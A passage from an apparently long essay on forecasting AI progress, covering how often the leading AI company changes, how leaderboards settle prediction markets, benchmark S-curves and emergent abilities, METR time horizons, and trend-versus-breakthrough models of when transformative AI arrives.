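Two of the ten completed leads in the table lasted longer than six months, and a third fell two days short. That 20% share is a bit higher than 14%, but with only ten cases, luck could easily explain the difference. The start date also matters. The count begins just as GPT-4's year-long lead ended. Starting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 instead lowers the rate to one change every four months and raises the chance to 22%.

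A company can also lose the lead and regain it. If three companies were equally likely to take first place from one another, today's leader would have a 37% chance of leading in six months. OpenAI has done much better than that, leading on 75% of the days between the end of February 2024 and November 9, 2026, compared with 21% for Anthropic and 4% for Google.

Over the same period, a forecaster who always predicted that the current leader would be leading six months later would have been right on 66% of days. One who always predicted OpenAI would have been right on 83%. The second rule benefits from hindsight, although GPT-4's long lead would have suggested it at the time. OpenAI led on fewer than half the days between June and November 2026, so that rule has already become less reliable.

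### What settles a market on the best model

A market on the "best AI model" has to specify a leaderboard, and that choice can determine which company wins. Good Judgment Open's questions used Chatbot Arena, where Google had taken first place by the end of September 2025, but OpenAI led Epoch's index throughout that month. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how good every model was could have picked the wrong company. Metaculus forecasters gave OpenAI an 81% chance of finishing 2024 in first place. OpenAI did lead Epoch's index at the end of that year, but Google led Chatbot Arena.

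The leaderboards again gave different rankings in November 2026, when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). On the Intelligence Index, which combines test results from the company Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 scores 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. But Fable 5.2 scored 65 at its maximum setting, which lets it do the most work on each problem. One setting lower, it ties with Astra at 62, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

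OpenAI came first on another benchmark, GDPx. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's 206 tasks, in fields such as chip design, law and trading, and ranks GPT-6.2 Astra highest despite finding it bad at software engineering. A market that used GDPx that month would have paid out on OpenAI, while one that used the Intelligence Index at maximum settings would have paid out on Anthropic. A market that used the lower setting and broke ties only by alphabetical order, which Polymarket uses as a last resort, would also have paid out on Anthropic.

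The rate of lead changes gives a rough check on market prices. If the lead changes once every three months on average, the current leader has a 90% chance of staying ahead for ten days and a 72% chance for a month. A trader who pays more than these odds imply needs another reason, such as knowing that no rival is about to launch.

### How far ahead is the leader?

In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company's rivals were three to nine months behind. In early 2026 AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, judged that the race was closer, with a lead of zero to two months among the top American companies. In the example of companies A and B, the leader has an 89% chance of being in front on a given date if the expected gap is three months, and is almost certain to be in front if it is nine months. The chance is 80% with a gap of two months and 50% with no gap.

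The size of a lead matters for safety as well as for betting. A company nine months ahead could pause for six months to fix a problem and still be in front, but a company one month ahead would lose half its lead in a two-week pause like OpenAI's.

A reader of AI Futures Project's essay objected that it may no longer make sense to say that any company leads, because the companies have concentrated on different things. The scores partly support this, since Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model took first place overall without leading on software engineering. Published scores also leave out models that companies use internally but haven't released, so the true gap between companies could be larger or smaller than the public one.

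### Countries and open-weight models

The lead has moved between companies but not between countries. Epoch AI found that American developers had built every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. That analysis covers models up to December 2025, but later scores show similar gaps. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max passed Google's November 2025 record after six months, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 passed OpenAI's December 2025 record after seven.

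The lag is therefore trend-like, and about six or seven months is a reasonable forecast for next year. But the question needs to specify how the lag is measured. Kimi K3 came out only about four and a half months after the first American model that outscored it, so counting back from the newest Chinese model gives a shorter lag than timing how long a Chinese model takes to beat an American record.

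Open-weight models, whose developers publish trained parameters that anyone can download and run, also lag behind the most capable models. Epoch AI estimated the lag at three months in October 2025 and, in a later analysis, at four months for the period since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags on some specialised tests, including six to seven months on cyber tasks and about seven months on reasoning about furniture assembly.

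The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, with closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests.

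The gap may not be narrowing in general, since Epoch's overall figure rose by a month. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. Public benchmarks may also underestimate the gap, by almost a factor of two according to *How far behind are open models*, which compares them with private tests. Part of that difference could come from the outside companies that host open-weight models for the private tests, if they run them in a degraded form.

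China taking the lead would be an event, and the lag helps only indirectly to forecast it. None of the 11 changes of leader put a Chinese company in the lead, so Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 13 chance, or about 8%, that the next one will. This is probably too high, because the rule ignores that Chinese models start half a year behind. However, a six-month pause by all the leading American companies would be enough to close that gap, and the chance of such a pause can't be estimated from the lag.

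### Which advantages last

A country's share of the world's chips changes slowly. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of global AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, where export controls have limited imports. If the world total tripled next year and China got 20% of the new chips, twice its share so far, its share of the total would rise only from 10% to about 17%. Electricity supply and buildings also change slowly, and few companies can pay for a gigawatt-scale data center.

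These advantages are more useful for identifying the contenders than for picking the winner. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set every record in the table, so a forecaster could reasonably give them most of the probability for next year. But heavy spending doesn't guarantee a place among them. Meta is one of the four largest spenders on data centers, and its Muse Spark model was six points below the record when it came out in April 2026.

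A lead that comes from a better method is shorter, because rivals copy the method. OpenAI's first reasoning models beat the old record by 6.6 points in September 2024, the largest margin in the table. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model within three points of OpenAI's best. OpenAI still held first place for 29 weeks, so a major discovery can give a lead of about half a year. But GPT-4's full year in first place now looks exceptional.

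### Could automated research make a lead permanent?

A company whose AI speeds up its research would get a better AI sooner, which could speed up its research again. Past lead changes would then be a poor guide to future ones, since they happened while people did most of the research.

This feedback alone doesn't lengthen a lead in months. Suppose a company's progress doubles from 14 to 28 points a year once its AI scores 180, and A reaches that score one month before B. A gains 2.3 points that month instead of 1.2, so the gap in points doubles. B speeds up in the same way when it reaches 180, and stays one month behind. The same is true of any rule in which a company's speed depends only on its own AI, because the follower repeats the leader's path a month later. The larger gap in points could still matter if a small difference in ability had large military or commercial effects.

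A's lead, measured in months, can grow only if A has something B can't copy, such as many more chips for experiments or a research model it keeps to itself. If A doubled its pace and B never did, after six months A's one-month lead would have grown to seven months of progress at the old pace.

Early signs of faster research have appeared, but at more than one company. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, says evaluators found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but this is a newsletter's summary and deserves less weight than the evaluators' own report would. Fable 5.2's score was well above trend, but Bogaart and colleagues stress that it is one data point.

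*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which set out the method behind Epoch's index, offers a way to test for acceleration. The method combines benchmarks of different difficulty into one long series without using dates or computing power, so any speed-up in the series would have to come from the scores. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, the record would rise above Epoch's 90% range after about five months.

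To show that one company's lead was durable, the gap in months between the top two companies would have to grow over several releases, and rivals' launches would have to stop changing the order. Faster progress at the frontier wouldn't show this. Fable 5.2's five-point margin equals about four months of progress, but GPT-6.2 Astra appeared eight days later, and on the Intelligence Index a change of setting removes Anthropic's lead.

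### Questions to ask instead of "who leads?"

Many people who ask which company or country will lead could make their decision without knowing the answer. A regulator wants to know how many companies it must supervise to cover the frontier, and a business signing a contract wants to know how far its supplier's model could fall behind the best one.

| Question | Recent answer | Remaining difficulty |
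|---|---|---|
| How many points separate the best two companies? | 0.8 in June 2026, 5 on November 9 | One launch can change it |
| How many companies are within three months of the frontier? | Two in mid-August 2026 | Some companies are close to the cutoff |
| How many months do Chinese models trail? | Six and seven for two recent American records | Methods of counting differ |
| What share of AI computing power is in each country? | 72% in the United States, about 10% in China | Smuggled chips are hard to count |

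A company counts as within three months of the lead if its best score matches or beats the record from three months earlier. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic met that test. Five companies met a six-month limit, including Moonshot and Alibaba from China. The count can still depend on tiny score differences, as at the end of 2025, when Anthropic's best model missed the three-month cutoff by 0.03 points. A forecaster who needs a more stable measure can ask for each company's lag in months.

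## Benchmark scores and capability milestones

The top score on Epoch's Capabilities Index is easier to forecast than which company will hold it, but few people need to know an index score. They usually want to know when AI will be able to do a particular task, such as finishing a month-long programming project or proving a famous conjecture. Questions about AI's abilities range from clearly trend-like to clearly event-like, depending on how much averaging goes into the answer.

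Training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, is the most trend-like measure, though the public cares about it least. It averages over a huge number of predictions and usually falls smoothly as developers use more computing power. An index over many benchmarks is the next most trend-like, because the oddities of individual tests partly cancel. A single benchmark is less trend-like, because it may have only a few dozen problems and one new technique can solve many of them at once. The public cares most about named feats, such as solving one particular problem, but these are the most event-like because there is nothing to average.

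### How steady improvement becomes a sudden pass

In the earlier example of a task with ten steps that must all succeed, small gains at each step became large gains on the whole task. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing the task is p^10, so raising p from 90% to 99% raises that chance from 35% to 90%. The table shows an imaginary model whose error rate at each step halves every year.

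| Year | Error rate per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.6% | Practically 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 11% | Practically 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 78% | 8% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 88% | 28% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 94% | 53% |

The error rate improves at the same rate every year, but the ten-step score follows an S-curve: it starts near zero, climbs steeply and then flattens. The hundred-step score follows almost the same curve about three years later, because reaching the same score requires an error rate a tenth as large. Someone who watched only the hundred-step task would see almost no progress for three years and then a rapid rise.

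A pass mark makes the change look even more abrupt. If a business will use the model only when it succeeds at least half the time, the ten-step task goes from "fail" to "pass" between years 2 and 3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which an underlying score rises smoothly with model scale but the benchmark records only whether it is above a threshold.

Small tests can hide early progress on tasks with many steps. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. On a test of 100 such tasks, it has a 91% chance of scoring zero, the same score as a model that can't do the task at all.

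A benchmark made up of separate questions also tends to produce an S-curve, because the questions differ in difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models each score as

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is larger when the questions are closer together in difficulty. The score is 50% when C equals D, and it takes a gain in ability of 4.4 ÷ α to go from 10% to 90%. On the paper's original scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. They would therefore take four years to climb from 10% to 90% on a benchmark with an α of 2, but only one year if α were 8. Short climbs are common in practice, since Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate (reach scores so high that they no longer separate the best models) within two years of release.

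### Are sudden abilities real?

In the early 2020s, researchers described many "emergent abilities" that larger language models had and smaller ones seemed to lack entirely. If these abilities really did appear suddenly, nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from small models.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most of the sudden jumps in ability came from the scoring. When GPT-3 models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones, scores jumped with model size if an answer counted only when every digit was right, but improved smoothly if the score was the number of wrong digits. Testing with more questions showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. In a large collection of published results, two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.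 The researchers also produced artificial "emergence" in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

Later work found jumps that remain under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two broad multiple-choice exams. The models began to improve only once their training loss fell below a certain level, whether the researchers measured accuracy, the probability of the right answer or the Brier score. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists other tasks with jumps under continuous metrics, including modular arithmetic and some translation. It also criticizes the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence, because four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below its cutoff.

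Chance can also make progress look sudden. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to add numbers, changing only the random starting conditions. The results fell into two separate groups, even under a continuous metric. If the share of training runs in the better group rises gradually with model size, a developer who trains one model of each size could see a sudden jump, even though the average of a hundred runs at each size would rise smoothly. Nobody trains a frontier model a hundred times, so the jump would still surprise a forecaster.

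Scoring therefore explains most, but not all, of the early claims. Before treating an ability as event-like, a forecaster should look for a finer measure, such as the number of steps completed.

### Predicting scores from loss and computing power

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, Owen (2024) extrapolated benchmark scores to models trained with ten times as much computing power. The forecasts missed by 6 percentage points on average for a combined score over many hard tasks, and by 18 points for individual tasks. Scores were especially hard to forecast before they reached the steep part of their S-curve.

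*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the difficulty of predicting benchmark scores to the probabilities that models give wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 20% and each of three wrong answers 10%, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the right answer 30% but one of the wrong answers 35%, so it answers incorrectly. The probability of the right answer has risen, as a forecaster would expect, but the score has fallen from 1 to 0.

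On one set of school science questions, computing power correlated strongly with the probability that models assigned to the right answer for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when the right answer was compared only with the other choices offered. Scoring by accuracy weakened the relationship further, and using the Brier score didn't restore it. A continuous metric can therefore remove an apparent jump without making the score predictable.

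*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) had more success by predicting results on hard tests from results on easier ones. Across 77 public models, a single measure of general ability explained nearly 80% of the variation in standard benchmark scores, and three measures explained about 97%. The paper accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. Several supposedly emergent abilities also followed S-curves that could be fitted from small models.

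A year later, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as training loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. Scores on one common-sense test followed a clean trend in one research group's experiments but went up and down in another's, although both groups trained models on several of the same text collections. These results don't contradict Ruan and colleagues, who started from other test scores instead of the loss, but they show that a forecaster can't assume a new task will follow a trend just because the loss does.

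Work in 2026 has improved the methods but has not resolved the question. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews evidence that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stay the same. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learned from other models' progress to predict accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-curve formula.

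In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of open-weight models to estimate the score that only the best 2% exceed at a given amount of training compute. They fitted the estimate to models from one period of about three months and checked it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models scoring below the estimate was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics, the estimated score for the same compute kept rising as training methods improved. Because the periods were short and the researchers didn't test the estimate on training runs larger than those used to fit it, the results are good evidence about next quarter's models but weak evidence about models several years away.

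An outsider can't use most of these methods on a frontier model. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that most require either a family of models trained at several sizes or meaningful scores from many models. Companies have results from such families but rarely publish them, so outsiders usually have to start from public scores.

### The Capabilities Index

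Epoch AI scales its Capabilities Index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so these scores don't make GPT-5 "15% better" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, slightly faster than the 14 points a year since September 2024.

This steady growth followed a sharp break. Epoch AI found that the best models that don't reason before answering had improved by about 6 points a year. Extending that trend from September 2024 would have given about 145 for September 2026, 21 points below the 166 that GPT-6 Astra scored that month. That gap equals a year and a half of progress at the new rate. An index averages over benchmarks, but a new training method can raise scores on most of them together, like the shared shocks that upset forecasts of chip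 supply.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the index and three other measures, and tested each on later data up to six months ahead. For the index, METR's task time horizon and a set of mathematics tests, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Progress on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, hadn't sped up. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the two lines, so the data can't establish whether growth will stay steady or keep speeding up. The three measures that showed acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models on them. Forecasters should therefore be more cautious about applying the trend to work such as negotiation or teaching.

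Old scores can also change, because Epoch AI recalculates everything as it adds models and benchmarks, according to Globaia, which republishes the index. Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 points in one edition and 153.1 in a later one. The 0.9-point drop equals only about three weeks of progress, but it could decide a bet on a narrow threshold.

### METR's task time horizon

METR measures a model's ability by its task time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. METR times people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt them, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The horizon is usually the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The ten-step example suggests why the horizon might grow exponentially, since halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete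 half the time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The growth rate depends heavily on the first year included.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Implied horizon in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 13 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 25 hours |
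| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 61 hours |

METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, when the three trends implied about 8, 11 and 20 hours. It reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours", so the two slower trends were too low. But in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It can't tell a horizon of 20 hours from one of 40, so nobody can properly check the fastest trend until METR has longer tasks.

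The question also has to specify the success rate. If a model were equally likely to fail in each minute of work, a 16-hour horizon at 50% success would shrink to 14 minutes at 99%. Even if horizons doubled every 89 days, it would take about a year and a half for later models to complete 16-hour tasks 99% of the time.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a model's index score predicted the logarithm of its time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.62 for the median single benchmark. Extrapolating the index to October 2028 gave a predicted horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. A fairly narrow range of index scores becomes a wide range of task lengths because the horizon grows exponentially with the score.

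### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

Scores on a single benchmark can rise much faster than the index. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on comparable settings.

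In March, a forecaster had nothing to extrapolate, because a score near zero doesn't show how close a model is to the steep part of the curve. By late July there were two useful points. A straight line through them would have given about 40% for early September. An S-curve, the shape used to forecast adoption, would have extended the growth in the ratio of solved to unsolved problems and given between 56% and 66%, depending on whether the first score is dated by the model's release or the benchmark's. The S-curve did much better, but one success based on two points doesn't prove it would do so again.

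Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, rose faster than forecasters expected in the benchmark's first months. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) surveyed 421 people about AI's progress in 2025. The best score was 2% when the survey opened. In December 2024, while it was still open, OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 24%. That was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement.

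The benchmark's hardest part, Tier 4, then went from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the first is from the original 50 problems and the second is from a corrected set of 43, which Epoch published in June 2026. The change in problems can't explain most of a rise this large, but it makes a precise growth rate meaningless.

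### Turning an error in the score into an error in the date

Many questions ask when a score will pass a threshold. The crossing-date rule gives the likely error:

error in the date = error in the level ÷ growth per year

If the Capabilities Index rises by 15 points a year, a forecast that is 3 points too low puts the date of reaching a given score about 10 weeks too late (3 ÷ 15 = 0.2 years).

Epoch's trend, fitted to records up to June 2026, reached 170 points on January 1, 2027. The top of its 90% range reached 170 in mid-August 2026 and the bottom around April 2027, a span of about eight months. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 170 in early November, about seven weeks before the central date, but its score of 174 was five months ahead of the trend. Records rise in jumps, so one model can be slightly early for one threshold and very early for the next.

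As with computing power, the growth rate matters more than today's level when the threshold is distant. A score 30 points above today's would take 2.1 years to reach at 14 points a year, 1.9 years at 16, and five years at the old rate of 6.

The rule works poorly near the top of a single benchmark. Suppose a score takes a year to climb from 10% to 90% along an S-curve. At 50%, it is rising at 110 percentage points a year, so a five-point error shifts the forecast date by about two weeks. At 95%, it is rising at only 21 points a year, so the same error shifts the date by 12 weeks, and at 99% the date is almost impossible to forecast.

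### When the rule breaks down

Flawed questions can put a threshold out of reach. If a tenth of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 90% and cannot pass a 95% threshold. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that its update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Models may also have seen the questions during training. Sarma and colleagues report that this has affected widely used tests, although Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence of it in frontier models' scores on a 2025 mathematics competition.

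Test settings can change a score more than months of progress do. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, and on the same day it scored 99.9% with features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working context. A question about when AI will pass 90% could resolve that day or remain open, depending on which setting counts. Binksmith and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem when OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3 on a programming benchmark. They didn't count the score because o3 had been allowed five attempts at each problem. They also later learned that the 35% starting level they had given respondents for a hacking test was too low, because a government institute had already measured 45%.

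Some milestones depend on a company's own labels. One question in the same survey was whether OpenAI would rate a model's persuasion risk as "High" by the end of 2025. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, so the question had no answer, regardless of how persuasive its models became.

For a specific feat that no index tracks, the main uncertainty is usually how much ability the feat requires. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will be able to run a small company unaided when the Capabilities Index reaches 190, but could be wrong by 15 points either way. With the index rising 15 points a year, the date could be off by a year in either direction, even if the forecast of the index is perfect. The forecast could also be wrong because the index omits something the job needs, such as handling a dishonest supplier, or because nobody tries the experiment or publishes the result.

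An average score on a mathematics benchmark can reveal little about when AI will solve a particular problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, then solved the tier's last problem that no AI had solved. A forecaster following the average could have expected AI to solve most of the problems during 2026, but would have needed to study the problems themselves to guess which would be last.

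## Whether transformative AI arrives by a trend or by a breakthrough

The arrival of transformative AI is harder to forecast than a benchmark score because forecasters disagree about how much ability it requires and whether today's methods can reach that level. Some expect it when a measured trend crosses a threshold. Others think it needs an idea that nobody has had yet, which would make its arrival event-like. Still others start from a trend but expect it to steepen as AI speeds up its own development.

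### Who expects what

Ajeya Cotra took the trend view in her 2020 report on "biological anchors" for Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then worked out when a developer could afford it. Her median date was around 2050.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thought Cotra's method was wrong. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander 2026), he expected a new approach to AI to make her calculation irrelevant, much as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but people could by 1920. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did because he thought either the current approach would work quickly or researchers would find a better one before the 2050s.

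Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, also thinks a new approach is necessary, because language models learn from text and not from how the physical world behaves. He therefore doubts forecasts that transformative AI will arrive soon. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that transformative AI requires a new idea and would arrive suddenly. In its account, a fairly simple "core of intelligence" is still undiscovered, the human brain proves that such a core is possible, and its discovery would take the world by surprise.

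Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, kept Cotra's threshold in his 2023 takeoff model but let AI do a growing share of the research. Alexander reports that this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Davidson also estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. *The AI explosion might never happen* gives his median as 2.9 years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5.

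### Moving the threshold in Cotra's forecast

To make a forecast like Cotra's, you choose a quantity and measure it today, set the level at which AI would be transformative, estimate how fast the quantity grows, and decide whether AI will change that growth. If you leave out the last step, the arithmetic is

years to wait = log(threshold ÷ today's level) ÷ log(growth factor per year)

Cotra measured progress in effective compute, which counts gains in algorithmic efficiency as extra computing power. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Alexander puts the remaining distance at about twelve factors of ten, which implies a threshold near 10³⁵ FLOP. He also reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The table starts from GPT-3 in mid-2020 and assumes constant growth.

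| Threshold (FLOP, with 2020 algorithms) | Date at 3.6-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 2033 | 2027 |
| 10³⁵ | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10⁴⁰ | 2051 | 2037 |
| 10⁴⁵ | 2060 | 2041 |

The last row is Cotra's most extreme anchor, the computation done by all animal brains over evolutionary history. Using it instead of 10³⁵ delays the date by less than ten years at the faster growth rate, even though it seems absurdly high. Each extra factor of ten adds 1.8 years at the slower rate and about one year at the faster rate. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 partly because she expected growth in spending to slow eventually.

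Most of the error in the growth rate came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the later estimate is 3 times. Replacing 1.3 with 3 and changing nothing else moves the date for 10³⁵ from 2042 to 2033.

Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered the rate because she thought progress on a transformative task would be slower than on a narrow benchmark. She said she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other part of the model. There was some evidence for a faster rate. A chess program cited in MIRI's 2013 essay matched Deep Blue's level six years later with a hundredth of the computation, which works out to 2.2-fold a year. But according to the essay,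 examples of very slow progress are easy to find.

The forecast missed because it assumed the wrong growth rate, which five years of data were enough to correct. The threshold is now less certain than the growth rate, because data on growth can't show whether 10³⁰ or 10⁴⁰ FLOP is enough for transformative AI. At the faster rate, those two thresholds are ten years apart.

### The AI Futures model

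AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses METR's task time horizon in place of comparisons with the brain. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", which could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. It then estimates how long AI would take to match the best human researchers' taste, meaning their skill at choosing directions and experiments. Finally, it estimates how fast a fully automated research effort would improve itself.

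The threshold is a guess here too. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, isn't sure whether an automated coder needs a horizon of one month or 100 years. If horizons double every four months, that 1,200-fold difference moves the forecast by only about 3.4 years.

Whether the doublings get faster matters more. Suppose the threshold is 15 doublings away and the first takes four months. If they all take four months, the wait is five years. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait is 2.6 years, and if each takes 10% longer, it is 10.6 years. The recent data aren't enough to tell which is right. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing the AI Futures model's setting for how doubling times change can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

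METR's alternative has eight parameters instead of 33. A simpler model is easier to check, but it may leave out something important. When two groups use much of the same evidence, similar forecast dates aren't independent confirmation.

The model's structure is also uncertain. AI Futures Project had earlier predicted full automation of coding three to five years sooner, and it attributes the later forecast mainly to better modelling, not new data. For example, the old model had ignored diminishing returns to research. Eli Lifland, another of the developers, therefore adjusts the new model's results. The model gave him a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. His 80% range ran from mid-2027 to 2085.

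### Treating arrival as an event with a rate

A forecaster who distrusts every proposed threshold can start from the fact that decades of research haven't yet produced the result. Davidson did this in a 2021 report on "semi-informative priors" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. He generalised Laplace's rule. If p is the chance of success on the very first trial and n trials have failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is

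1 ÷ (1/p + n)

Laplace's rule sets p at one half. Davidson thought that was far too high for an ambitious research goal. His central value was about 1 in 300 per year, counting from the start of AI research in 1956.

After 70 years without success, this gives a 0.5% chance of success within the next two. But far more people work on AI now than in 1956, so Davidson counted trials by research effort and by computing power as well as by calendar year. As a simplified example, suppose AI researchers do as much work in the next two years as in the previous 70. Those two years then count as 70 trials, and the chance of success rises to 16%.

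Davidson's overall estimate, made before ChatGPT, was an 8% chance by 2036. He meant it as a starting point for someone who hadn't yet looked at what AI systems could do. The method doesn't require choosing a threshold, but in this example, counting work instead of years changed the answer by a factor of 30.

### How often does technology jump?

AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting, looked for sudden jumps in nearly 40 historical technology trends. It found ten events that each produced more than a century of progress at the previous rate in a single step. For example, nuclear weapons abruptly increased explosive power per unit of weight, and the telegraph cable abruptly increased the speed of sending a message across the Atlantic. The researchers chose some trends because people already suspected a jump in them, so large jumps are probably rarer than this count suggests.

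The economist Robin Hanson argues that in most fields many small improvements add up to more than the few large ones, and that citations to research papers suggest computer science is no exception. His argument is weaker if the distribution of innovation sizes has a heavier tail. Suppose a field produces 1,000 innovations a year and their sizes follow a power law. With a tail exponent of 2, the largest typically contributes about 2% of the year's progress. With a heavier tail, at an exponent of 1.2, it contributes about 9%, which is still far from a revolution. Yudkowsky would reply that we can learn little from the sizes of past innovations about the first machine able to redesign itself.

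AI's own record so far favors Cotra and Hanson. Alexander finds only two kinks in it: the size of training runs began rising faster around 2010, and task time horizons began rising faster around 2024. Both changed the speed of progress along an existing measure without making that measure useless, whereas Yudkowsky's new paradigm would make it useless.

### What Christiano and Yudkowsky would count as evidence

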